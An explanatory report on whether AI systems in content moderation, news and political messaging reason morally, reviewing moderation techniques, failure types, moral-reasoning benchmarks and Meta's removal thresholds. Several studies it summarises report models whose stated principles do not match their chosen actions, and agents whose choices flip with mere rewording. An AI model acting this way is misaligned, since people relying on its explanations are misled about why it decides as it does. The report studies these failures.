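# AI Without Moral Reasoning in Content Moderation, News and Political Influence

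## What does it mean to say that an AI system lacks moral reasoning?

Social media platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide which posts stay up. News organisations use it to write and summarise stories, and political campaigns use it to draft messages to voters. This work used to need a person's ethical judgement, and people often complain that the AI systems now doing it have none. The complaint can mean several things, and a single case helps to tell them apart.

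Suppose a photograph shows a child lying wounded after an air strike. A human rights worker posts it with a caption that gives the place and date and calls the strike a war crime. A supporter of the attackers posts the same photograph with a caption that cheers the strike. Most people would want a platform to treat the two posts differently. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes content that celebrates other people's suffering but lets users share some graphic content to raise awareness of current events.

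Real cases come close to this one. *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2024), a ruling by the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, concerns a video from November 2023. The video showed the aftermath of a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City, with children lying lifeless or injured on the ground. Although the caption condemned the attack, Meta's automated systems removed the post. The user appealed to Meta without success, and then to the Board.

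### What three kinds of system do with the photograph

The simplest technique is hash matching. The platform computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each upload and compares it with a bank of fingerprints of known items. *Algorithmic content moderation*, a 2020 primer by Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, explains why platforms avoid cryptographic hashes: changing the colour of one pixel would produce a completely different fingerprint, so anyone could evade detection by cropping the picture. Perceptual hashing relies on features that people notice, such as shapes, so it survives small edits. A Meta spokesperson confirmed in The Markup's *How automated content moderation works even when it doesn't work* (2024) that Instagram uses hashes to "catch known violating content". A photograph's fingerprint doesn't include the caption, so the platform blocks both the rights worker's post and the supporter's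 if the photograph is in a bank of items to block, and lets both through if it is in no bank.

A classifier is a model that gives an item a score for belonging to a category, such as hate speech or graphic violence. Engineers train it on examples that people have labelled, so it can score a photograph that nobody has uploaded before. When the image is the only input, the two posts get the same score. A classifier that also takes in the caption may score them differently, because words like the supporter's appeared more often in the examples that people labelled as violations. But the simplest text classifiers that Gorwa and colleagues describe ignore word order and grammar, so they treat "they cheered as the bombs fell" and "we cheered as the bombs fell" as nearly the same caption. The platform's thresholds and written policies determine what happens to a post at a given score.

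Developers train a large language model (LLM) on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. Many current models also accept images, so a platform can give one the photograph, the caption and the platform's written policy, and ask for a decision with reasons. The model may well return "keep, with a warning" for the rights worker and "remove" for the supporter, along with a paragraph about evidence and dignity that a person could have written. This output looks like moral reasoning, but whether moral reasoning produced it is a separate question.

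A thoughtful editor would first ask whether the photograph is genuine and comes from the strike named in the caption, whether the child is alive, whether a relative might object to publication, and whether blurring the face would weaken the picture as evidence. The editor might even hesitate over the supporter's post, since a boast can help identify who carried out an attack, and decide to hide it from the public while keeping a copy for investigators. The editor may still reach the same two decisions as the LLM, in which case any difference between them lies in how they reached those decisions.

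### Moral reasoning, performance and competence

Moral reasoning means deciding what to do based on the morally relevant facts of a case. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) divides it into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, working out which moral considerations they raise, weighing the considerations that conflict, and recommending a reasonable action that fits that weighing.

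The relevant facts in the rights worker's post include the child's injury, the recognisable face and the accusation in the caption. They become considerations when we say why they matter. The face matters because of the child's dignity and privacy, the injury because it can distress people who come across it unprepared, and the accusation because the public has an interest in learning of a possible crime. When Meta's policy staff reviewed similar videos in *Violent and Graphic Content in Human Rights Abuse Contexts* (2023), they set the dignity of the people shown, the danger of normalising violence and the risk of psychological trauma to viewers against the use of such videos to raise awareness of atrocities.

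An editor who weighs these may conclude that the public interest prevails, provided that adults choose whether to look and children do not see the picture. The editor would then keep the post behind a warning and an age limit, because neither deleting it nor showing it to everyone would fit that conclusion. For the supporter's post, the harm outweighs the public interest, because the caption adds humiliation to the injury and does little to inform anyone. The rules in Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content* lead to much the same decisions. Meta puts many photographs of grave injury behind a warning screen and limits them to adults, but removes them when a caption makes "sadistic remarks", which it defines as expressing joy or pleasure at suffering.

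The first of the four steps is easy to underrate because anyone describing the case has already done it. The paragraphs above explain who posted the photograph and why, whereas a moderation system gets an image file, some text and perhaps an account history. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) uses the term "moral sensitivity" for the ability to pick out what matters from such material when nobody has marked the important parts in advance.

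People who reason well can still disagree on many moral questions, so Snoswell and colleagues ask that a moral reasoner's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, not that it always reach the one correct verdict. It should also be able to justify its verdicts with adequate reasons and treat morally similar cases alike, and any mistakes it makes should be reasonable. The dispute over a caption in the Oversight Board's *Video after Nigeria church attack* (2023) shows why some latitude is needed. Meta reviewed footage that it held in one of its banks, found that the footage itself broke no rule, and took it out of the bank. The company still defended its removal of one Instagram post, arguing that readers could take the hashtags as "glorifying violence and minimising the suffering of the victims". A majority of the Board considered the same hashtags and concluded that the post should go back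 up.

A system shows moral performance when it produces outputs that people find morally acceptable, by whatever process, and moral competence when it produces them because of the morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, drew this distinction in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), saying, "You can perform well but not understand." The article gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which people usually excuse when the lie protects a surprise party but not because it is Monday. Likewise, a morally competent system would change its decision about the photograph if the caption expressed glee instead of grief, but not if someone posted the same caption on another day or in a different font.

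Moral reasoning is part of moral competence. Snoswell and colleagues distinguish the ability to understand moral concepts and reasons from the ability to act on them. A model that analysed the two posts flawlessly and then deleted both would have the first ability but not the second.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who objects that a moderation system "has no morals" may only mean that it gives wrong answers, such as taking down the rights worker's post or leaving the supporter's post up. Removing the first post is a false positive if the platform's rules permit it, and leaving the second up is a false negative if the rules forbid it. Anyone with access to the decisions and the rules can count these errors without a theory of how the system works. One such measure is enforcement precision, the share of all removals that were correct under the platform's own rules.

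A different objection is that the system gives right answers for no moral reason. A classifier might correctly remove the supporter's post, but only because the caption contains a flame emoji and most training examples with that emoji happened to be violations. It would also tend to remove a mourner's post with the same emoji. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) make a comparison with mathematics, where being able to predict people's answers to problems is not mathematical competence. Since the objection is about how the system reaches its answers, counting the correct ones cannot settle it. It helps more to vary the case and see which changes alter the decision.

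The third objection is that nobody can hold the system responsible. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) distinguish competence from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for one's conduct. A human moderator who deletes the wrong post can explain the mistake, apologise and face discipline, while a hash bank could do none of this even if it never produced a false match. Snoswell and colleagues take the same view of language models. When they write about what an LLM ought to do, they assign any guilt or blame for failure to the user or the developer.

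Some of the confusion comes from the word "competence". Freire and colleagues note that if the term applies only to agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current LLMs lack it. That would be true however well a model handled the photograph. Here, competence means only that the relevant considerations produce the output, and experiments can provide evidence about whether they do.

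### Four kinds of failure, and a test

Even when everyone agrees that a result was bad, a lack of moral reasoning may have had little to do with it. The table lists four ways things go wrong.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition failure | The system gets the facts wrong. | A classifier gives stage make-up in a school play a high score as a real wound. |
| Judgement failure | The system has the facts but misses or misweighs what matters morally about them. | An LLM has both the photograph and the condemning caption, and returns "remove" because the wound is graphic. |
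| Rule failure | The system applies its rule correctly, and the rule gives a bad result. | A platform bans all pictures of wounded children, and its system removes the rights worker's post. |
| Process failure | An error stands or spreads because nobody checks it or the affected person cannot contest it. | The rights worker appeals, and a second automated score rejects the appeal. |

A failure is one of judgement if a decision-maker with the same information and sound moral reasoning would have acted differently. "The same information" means the facts as the system had them. A person who looked at the school play would do better than the classifier, but because of better recognition rather than better ethics. If told that the wound was real, that person might have made the same decision. The comparison must also keep the rule fixed. A conscientious moderator bound by a total ban on pictures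 of wounded children would also remove the rights worker's post, so any poor moral reasoning lies with whoever wrote the ban.

Under the test, a hash match that takes down the rights worker's post is a rule failure. Even a wise editor could not tell the two posts apart from a fingerprint alone, so the fault lies with the people who put the photograph in the bank and chose to remove every copy whatever the caption. If an LLM could ask for a missing caption but didn't, that would be a failure of judgement, because Snoswell and colleagues count the ability to recognise that one needs more information as essential to effective moral agency. Where reasonable editors would disagree, as Meta and the Board did over the hashtags, neither side fails the test.

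One incident can involve several kinds of failure. The Oversight Board (2022) ruled on a graphic video from Sudan that Meta had removed. The removal showed a rule failure, because Meta's rule prohibited all videos of dismemberment outside medical settings, whatever their purpose, even though its stated aim was to let people share such material to raise awareness of human rights abuses. There was also a process failure. Meta exempted the post as newsworthy but, according to the Board, took nearly five weeks to restore it because of an internal miscommunication. Enforcement precision would not reveal the fault in the rule, because it counts a removal as correct if it follows the rule, even when the rule is bad.

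Rules can also permit too much. The Oversight Board's *Image of gender based violence* (2024) concerned a post that mocked a woman's serious injuries. Meta removed the post under its bullying policy only after the Board took up the case. The Board noted that the post would not have broken that policy if the woman had not been identifiable. A rule like this would allow a cheering caption on a photo of a wounded child if the child's face was turned away.

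The process failure is the clearest part of the Al-Shifa case. In a ruling quoted in JURIST's *Oversight Board reverses Meta removal of two social media posts* (2023), the Board found that a classifier score had decided both the removal and the user's appeal, without any human review. Whether the removal was also a judgement failure depends on whether the classifier's inputs included the caption. The obvious remedy for a process failure is human oversight, meaning any arrangement in which a person can review, correct or stop an automated decision. However, having a reviewer does not guarantee a real check, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when their own judgement or evidence points the other way, a tendency called automation bias.

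### Why moderation, news and political messaging belong together

The photograph may spread beyond the platform where it first appeared. A news site may use a model to summarise the story, and the summary may name the party that carried out the strike or mention only that a child was hurt. A campaign may use a model to build a message around the picture for voters the campaign expects it to move. In each case an automated system shapes what the public sees, across too many items for any person to follow individually.

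The March 2019 attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, illustrates that scale. Gorwa and colleagues report that users tried to upload versions of the gunman's video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in the first 24 hours, or roughly seventeen times a second, and that the company automatically blocked about 1.2 million of these attempts. At that rate, people had to make most of their ethical choices in advance, when they decided which videos to put in the bank and what should happen when an upload matched one.

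## Can today's language models reason about right and wrong?

People often find what LLMs write about moral problems convincing. Joshua May told UAB Reporter that in recent studies, many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to other people's, and even to the New York Times's Ethicist column. May doubts that this amounts to moral expertise. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, 2026), he and co-authors including Julia Haas and Sophie Bridgers explain why good answers are weak evidence of moral competence.

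*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) summarises the facsimile problem: a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. Models are trained on the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, so they can answer a familiar case well by reproducing what people have written. Haas and colleagues therefore want new cases, designed so that a model cannot infer which answer its questioner wants. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

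Another difficulty, which they call moral multidimensionality, is that whether an act is acceptable depends on many features of its context. According to UAB Reporter, they would therefore vary both relevant and irrelevant details of each case. They would also vary the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to identical questions when researchers asked for a short written reply instead of a multiple-choice answer. The last problem is pluralism, since customs and norms differ between cultures. No test can settle whose answers to count as correct, so they suggest a global effort to write culturally specific evaluations.

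Other researchers have now run experiments similar to several of these proposals. Together, the experiments cover each step of moral reasoning, from noticing the relevant facts to acting on a conclusion.

### Picking out the facts that matter

Most test cases make the first step easy. Kilov and colleagues point out that the writer of a test case usually leaves out background detail, describes events with words such as "steal" or "lie", and ends with a choice between two actions. They ran two experiments to find out how much this helps the models.

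For the first, they took 12 cases of this kind from published datasets. Six LLMs and 22 members of the public listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, drew a conclusion and identified what further information would be useful. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. Four of the six models did significantly better than the public at picking out the relevant features, and no model did significantly worse on any of the five tasks. The margins were modest. GPT-4o had the largest lead on relevant features, 0.33 on a log-odds scale, which means assessors would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

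The second experiment used 12 new cases from an unpublished collection of everyday stories. The researchers removed morally loaded language and left the relevant facts mixed with irrelevant ones. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse than the public at identifying the morally relevant features, and Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing them. Claude's deficit of 0.35 means that assessors would choose its answer over the public's about 41% of the time. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as the public. None of the models differed significantly from people in giving reasons for the features they had listed or in reaching a conclusion.

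A reported post resembles the second set of cases more than the first, since nobody has tidied it up for the moderator. But the size of the reversal is uncertain. For each case the researchers picked the best of several human answers but used each model's first answer, so the models had to match better-than-typical human work. The two experiments also used different assessors, mostly North American in one and mostly British in the other.

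In the second experiment, the assessors rated professional philosophers no higher than the public. Training in philosophy may not help with everyday dilemmas, or untrained assessors may fail to recognise better reasoning. If the second explanation is right, their ratings of the models are less informative too.

### Marking the reasoning instead of the verdict

One solution to the problem of untrained assessors is a detailed marking scheme. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 53 experts in moral philosophy write 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Some dilemmas are domestic, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In others, an AI agent must make the decision itself, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each criterion is weighted from −3 (a critical fault) to +3 (a critically important point). An LLM,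 GPT-oss-120b, judges whether a response meets each criterion.

The researchers mainly marked "thinking traces", the working that a reasoning model produces before its answer. Across 14 models, the traces satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 47.9% of those about logical process, which concern how a response brings conflicting considerations together. (The paper's text gives lower averages, 77.5% and 41.5%, which do not match its own model-by-model results.)

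Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in a summary also titled *MoReBench*, illustrate the gap with a school chess programme. Students rely so heavily on an AI tutor that they have stopped thinking for themselves, but cutting back its help might hurt them in an important tournament. Neither model's response was harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the threat to genuine learning but dropped it when forming its answer, while GPT-5-mini weighed learning against the tournament and proposed a tutor that adapts how much help it gives.

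Scores on the benchmark had almost no correlation with scores in mathematics or coding, and the largest model in a family often did worse than a smaller one. Chiu and colleagues suggest that a large model may work through steps internally that a small model has to write out. If so, marking the written trace would miss some of the large model's reasoning. For closed models such as GPT-5, the trace is also usually a generated summary, which can omit steps.

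Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces met 26.9% of the logical-process criteria, the lowest figure among the 14 models. Yet when Zhu and Lazar marked open-ended answers from 13 models against the philosophers' criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 75.1 out of 100. The two measures are not identical, but the contrast suggests that its low score on the traces reflects what they displayed more than what the model could do.

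In a separate set of 150 cases from the benchmark, the researchers told models which ethical theory to follow. The models averaged 65.9% when reasoning from Kantian duty and 64.8% from utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total happiness they produce. They averaged only 58.0% for Aristotle's ethics of character and 56.7% for contractarianism, which derives moral rules from what self-interested people would agree to. All four theories come from Western philosophy, and 83% of the experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. The benchmark therefore tests whether models can move between philosophical theories, but it is a much weaker test of how they handle moral differences between cultures.

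### What happens when the models write the marking scheme

Zhu and Lazar accept that moral reasoning is the right target but argue that the benchmark underestimates the models. The philosophers had to list everything a good analysis might contain, while the models had to write a single analysis. No sensible analysis includes every relevant consideration, so leaving one out does not prove that the writer was unaware of it.

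They therefore gave each model the philosophers' task of writing a marking scheme, for 100 of the dilemmas. The same judge, GPT-oss-120b, checked how many of the philosophers' points each model included. Three frontier models captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of those points, weighted by importance. Their open-ended answers to the same dilemmas had scored between 68.2 and 71.9.

| Model | Philosophers' points captured in the model's scheme (%) | Score for open-ended answer |
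|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The last four rows raise a problem because Llama 3.1 8B captured more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Llama 3.1 8B is small by current standards, with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On open-ended answers, every frontier model scored almost ten points or more above every small one, but that gap disappeared when the models wrote marking schemes.

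Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. That may be true, but the models could also have scored as they did if the test were easy to pass with a long, general list. Harm, consent, honesty, fairness and the interests of everyone affected come up in nearly every dilemma. Researchers could check by marking a model's list against the criteria for a different dilemma. If it still scored well, much of its score would come from being general.

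A model that lists the right considerations for a case still has to weigh them, which is the hardest step. For the photograph of the wounded child, a small model could easily list the child's dignity, the distress to viewers, the picture's value as evidence and the public interest. The same list would apply to the supporter's gloating post. The two decisions differ because the caption changes how much each consideration matters, and a system can name all four without being able to say how much each one matters. Zhu and Lazar distinguish the knowledge that a marking scheme displays from the ability to organise a sound answer.

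The first of Zhu and Lazar's two further arguments compares the points that only a model or only a philosopher raised. Across 100 cases and 11 models, they counted 5,748 instances of a consideration that a model included and the philosopher did not, and 2,542 of the reverse. This ratio of 2.26 to 1 is more impressive because the philosophers were especially likely to have points of their own in these cases. But much of the models' surplus is advice on how to reason or present an answer, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or framing the dilemma in a balanced way. If we count only consequences, duties and role obligations, the models added 1,448 points and the philosophers 1,330. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' extra content may not count as substantive moral considerations.

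They also argue that the philosophers broke the benchmark's own rules. Under the instructions, a criterion should describe what most good responses would include, without requiring one particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the criteria failed this requirement and proposed more general versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked. Under the revised scheme, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

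Some of the original criteria were probably too narrow, and marking a response down for taking another reasonable route is a real flaw. But more general criteria will almost always raise scores, and here two models decided how general to make them. Zhu and Lazar note that some of the philosophers' criteria required a response both to identify a consideration and to explain how it affected the overall reasoning. They treat this as bundling two demands into one, but doing both is also a fair description of weighing, so a revision that removed such demands would make the test less able to detect the skill in dispute. The revised scores again do little to separate strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, scored 89.0, almost five points above Claude Sonnet 4.

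*MoReBench*, the original benchmark, includes a small comparison with people on the same task. Experts wrote essays of around 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas, aiming for high quality. The essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of a possible 1, depending on which conclusion the experts had to defend. If experts writing carefully get little more than half marks, a model's score of 70 out of 100 is hardly evidence that it reasons badly. But the essays were short and the sample was small, so the comparison is too limited to conclude that models reason better than philosophers.

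The reply therefore rebuts the claim that the benchmark exposed a serious deficit. It gives good evidence that models can produce the considerations philosophers regard as relevant when given a neatly described dilemma. There is less evidence that they weigh those considerations well, and Zhu and Lazar say their method cannot test whether a recommendation follows coherently from the weighing.

### Whether the action fits the reasons

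A model that weighs considerations properly should choose the action that its reasons support. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for mismatches between reasons and chosen actions in more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. These included the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife.

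The researchers classified the models' responses with a scale from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. The lower stages cover reasoning based on punishment and self-interest, the middle stages cover social expectations and rules, and the two highest, stages 5 and 6, cover abstract principles. About half of human adults reason at stage 4, which centres on rules and social order, and roughly a fifth reason at stages 5 and 6. Of the models' responses, 86% fell into stages 5 and 6. Both small and large models showed this pattern, whether or not the researchers asked them to reason step by step. Each model also stayed at nearly the same stage from one dilemma to the next.

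Stated reasoning was fairly strongly associated with chosen action (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but a subset of models showed a mismatch. GPT-oss-120b, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had the largest gaps. They defended their choices in the language of universal principles but chose actions that the researchers associated with stage 3 or 4. DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen3 model, both trained specifically for reasoning, had the smallest gaps. Kasat and colleagues call the general pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models how mature moral reasoning sounds without the development that usually lies behind it.

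Kohlberg's stages describe why people choose an action, and people can defend the same action at different stages. Someone might refuse to steal the drug out of fear of prison or out of respect for a law that everyone has reason to accept. Assigning a stage to the choice itself is therefore questionable, which makes the mismatch less damaging. The finding that models stay at one stage across dilemmas is also weaker than it sounds, because two responses can both appeal to principle but pick out quite different facts, and a scale that places nearly every response near the top can barely distinguish them.

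Kasat and colleagues raise a related worry about their own results. The highest stages resemble the answers that developers reward in training, so high scores may show only that the training and the scale favour the same kind of answer. They also say that behavioural experiments cannot prove their explanation. Still, the study gives good reason not to take principled language as a sign of principled decisions. To show that a model's language doesn't match how it decides, it would help to change a morally relevant fact and see whether its explanation and choice change together.

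### Changes that should make no difference

The opposite experiment is to change something irrelevant and check that the verdict stays the same. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short emotional stories before moral questions in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* A pleasant story might describe a picnic, an unpleasant one a foul smell, and a neutral one getting ready for work. They excluded anything, such as a death in the family, that might excuse a person from their usual duties.

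Each question in one set offered two actions, one that followed a common moral rule and one that broke it. Some were easy, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers used the probabilities a model gave the two options to calculate how likely it was to follow the rule. Unpleasant stories reduced that likelihood in easy cases for all four models tested, and the average drop for Llama 3.2 3B was over 30%.

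Llama 3.2 3B is a very small model, and every kind of story lowered its score, including the pleasant ones. Much of the drop therefore came from putting any extra text before the question. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the models' scores by at most a little over 10% on average in the easy cases. The largest model, GPT-4.1, was steadier. The stories made no significant difference to its verdicts when the researchers asked whether other people's everyday actions were wrong, or who was at fault in disputes posted on Reddit.

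Such influences can affect people too. Shaw and colleagues took their idea from psychological experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, although critics dispute how reliable those experiments are. But models may be worse in some respects. Zhu and Lazar cite Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) as reporting that LLMs show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions.

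Newer and larger models also have this problem. Libert and colleagues tested nine frontier models in three simulated jobs. In one, a customer-support agent must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned it down because they can't afford it. In another, an agent at a financial service must decide whether to answer a question about data policy directly or just link to the policy. In the third, an agent must decide whether to intervene in a chemical leak at once or wait for legal review. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario with the same morally relevant facts and the same numbers, and ran every version 100 times at each of five levels of stakes.

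Rewording alone changed the models' behaviour a great deal. In each model's worst case, the rate of choosing a given action differed between two versions of the same scenario by 99 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 97 for GPT-5.4. Only Mistral Large, at 46, stayed below 50. These differences are far too large to come from chance variation between runs.

The same experiment contains evidence in the models' favour. As the stakes rose, verdicts mostly moved steadily in one direction or stayed the same; they wavered noticeably in only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial and in 2% when it equalled half the customer's monthly pension. We would hope to see this shift in a system that responds to the customer's interests.

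A model that firmly favors one choice can fail to adjust when the circumstances change. In the data-policy scenario, Claude almost always gave the customer a direct answer. It often did so even in a version where the considerations no longer conflicted, because the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer preferred to read the policy online. GPT-5.4 handled such clear-cut versions of this scenario perfectly but was erratic when the considerations did conflict. Success in one scenario was also a poor predictor of success in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 for coherence on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data policy.

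### How far the evidence reaches

These studies tested different models and relied on different judges, which explains some of their disagreement.

| Study | Models tested | How the researchers judged the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Kilov and colleagues | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3 | Members of the public compared pairs |
| *MoReBench* | Three GPT-5 models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, three Gemini 2.5 models, two GPT-oss, two DeepSeek and two Qwen3 models | GPT-oss-120b applied philosophers' criteria |
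| Zhu and Lazar | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four small models for the main comparison; 13 models for the revised scheme | GPT-oss-120b marked; GPT-5.4 matched and rewrote criteria |
| Kasat and colleagues | Four Qwen3 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3.1 and R1, GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120b, Llama 4 Scout and 3.3, Ministral 8B | LLM judges assigned Kohlberg stages |
| Shaw and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, GPT-4.1 | Probabilities of the possible verdicts |
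| Libert and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, GLM 5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Llama 3.3 | Software recorded the action taken |

People who say that models "only match patterns" may mean that models repeat answers from their training data. That is hard to reconcile with the new, untidy cases, on which half of the models tested did as well as the public, or with Claude's response to the rising price of the upgrade. Or they may mean that statistical patterns learned in training produce everything a model writes. This is true, but competence depends on whether those patterns follow the morally relevant features of a case, which the claim doesn't settle.

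So far, today's language models reason about right and wrong partly and unevenly. Libert and colleagues see two possible explanations for their findings, and their data fit both. A model may have a consistent moral policy that surface details distort, in which case developers could train it to ignore changes of wording. Or it may have no underlying policy, and the wording is part of what determines each verdict. In that case, only restrictions on how people deploy the model would help.

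Either way, nobody deciding whether to use a model today can estimate from three scripted scenarios how often it would go wrong in a real deployment. None of these experiments had a model enforce a platform's rules on reported posts, edit a news story or advise a voter, and none showed a model giving stable verdicts across the range of wording and irrelevant detail that such work involves. A platform that tried a model on one version of its written policy and liked the decisions would still need to check whether a slight rewording of the policy reversed them.

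## How does an automated system decide whether a post stays up?

Suppose that after a week of unrest in a town, a Facebook user posts a photograph of a burnt-out shop with the words "They're coming down Mill Road tonight. Be ready for them." The user may be a shopkeeper telling neighbours to lock up and leave, or an organiser telling friends to come and fight. A rule against inciting violence should allow the post if it is a warning and forbid it if it is a call to fight, but the words and the picture are the same in both cases.

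Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which European Union law requires, describes the checks a post would face. One check limits how fast an account can post, whatever the content, to stop bots. The others compare the post with known violations or estimate how likely it is to be a new one.

### Matching and scoring

Meta uses hash matching and similar techniques on text, links, audio and video as well as images, and typically removes anything identical or nearly identical to a known violation. If someone used the photograph of the shop last week to celebrate the arson, and Meta added it to the bank, Meta would probably remove the new post too, whatever its caption and whoever wrote it. Meta reviews a bank entry again if, for example, an unusual number of people appeal, but by then Meta may have removed many permitted posts that matched it.

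If nothing matches, a classifier estimates how likely the post is to break a particular rule. Meta's reviewers mark which policy a violating post breaks, and engineers use these labels to train the classifiers. A classifier trained this way learns how reviewers applied the policy, including their mistakes, rather than the policy's text. If reviewers often treated "be ready for them" as a threat, the classifier will tend to give the phrase a high score, even if the policy wasn't meant to prohibit it.

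The score may draw on more than the words and the picture, such as the account's history. But it is unlikely to reflect whether the author owns a shop on Mill Road, whether the readers are forty neighbours or forty thousand strangers, or what happened on the road last night. The system can also fail to use information in the post itself. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes a nudity classifier that removed a breast cancer awareness picture even though the words "Breast Cancer" appeared across the top in Portuguese.

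Before fully launching a new classifier, Meta records the decisions it would make without letting it act on them, and human reviewers check those decisions against current posts. This should expose obvious mistakes. It is less useful for the Mill Road post, because a reviewer who doesn't know the town may be no better than the classifier at judging which decision was right.

Meta relies on automation much more for some rules than for others. The figures below cover Facebook posts and similar content in the European Union from January to June 2025.

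| Rule | Removals | Share that Meta automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All rules, including others | 23.8 million | 81% |

Without spam, the overall share falls to about 66%. We would expect this pattern if Meta used automation less where meaning depends on who is speaking to whom, but we can't tell from the figures alone whether this is the reason. The figures also include only removals. If a classifier gives a real call to violence a low score and nobody reports it, the post stays up and never appears in the table.

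### Choosing the threshold

Somebody has to choose a threshold before a score can determine what happens to a post. Suppose the Mill Road post scores 0.6 and the scores are calibrated, meaning about 60% of posts with this score break the rule. Let F be the harm from a wrongful removal, M the harm from a missed violation, and p the probability that the post breaks the rule.

Removing the post is a mistake only if the post is permitted, so removal has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Leaving it up is a mistake only if it breaks the rule, which gives an expected cost of pM. Removal is the better choice when

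(1 − p)F < pM.

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), so the platform should remove the post when

p > F/(F + M).

| How bad the two mistakes are | Threshold | Decision at a score of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad (F = M) | 0.5 | Remove |
| A missed violation is four times as bad (M = 4F) | 0.2 | Remove |
| A wrongful removal is nine times as bad (F = 9M) | 0.9 | Leave up |

In the last row, if M is 1 and F is 9, removing the post has an expected loss of 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, and leaving it up has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The platform should therefore leave the post up, even though it probably breaks the rules. Criminal courts accept a similar result when they acquit someone who is probably guilty, because they regard convicting an innocent person as the worse mistake.

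The labelled examples cannot supply F and M, so someone at the platform has to decide how bad it is to silence a shopkeeper compared with helping a mob to gather, even if they only do so by picking a threshold that seems sensible. The formula works for any losses, including the company's own fines and lost advertising. Calling a threshold optimal therefore tells us little unless we know whose losses F and M measure.

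A system that uses one fixed threshold for a whole policy also ignores how much harm a mistake would do. A genuine warning about an attack and a joke about a football match might both score 0.6. Wrongly removing the warning could lead to deaths, while wrongly removing the joke would do little harm. A thoughtful moderator would consider that difference, but the score only gives the probability of a violation, so the system treats the two posts alike.

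In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta's filters would need much higher confidence before removing content, according to the transcript in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (Hendrix, 2025). He called this a trade-off because Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts. In the formula's terms, he was raising the threshold by treating F as larger relative to M. For less serious violations, Meta would wait for someone to report a post before acting.

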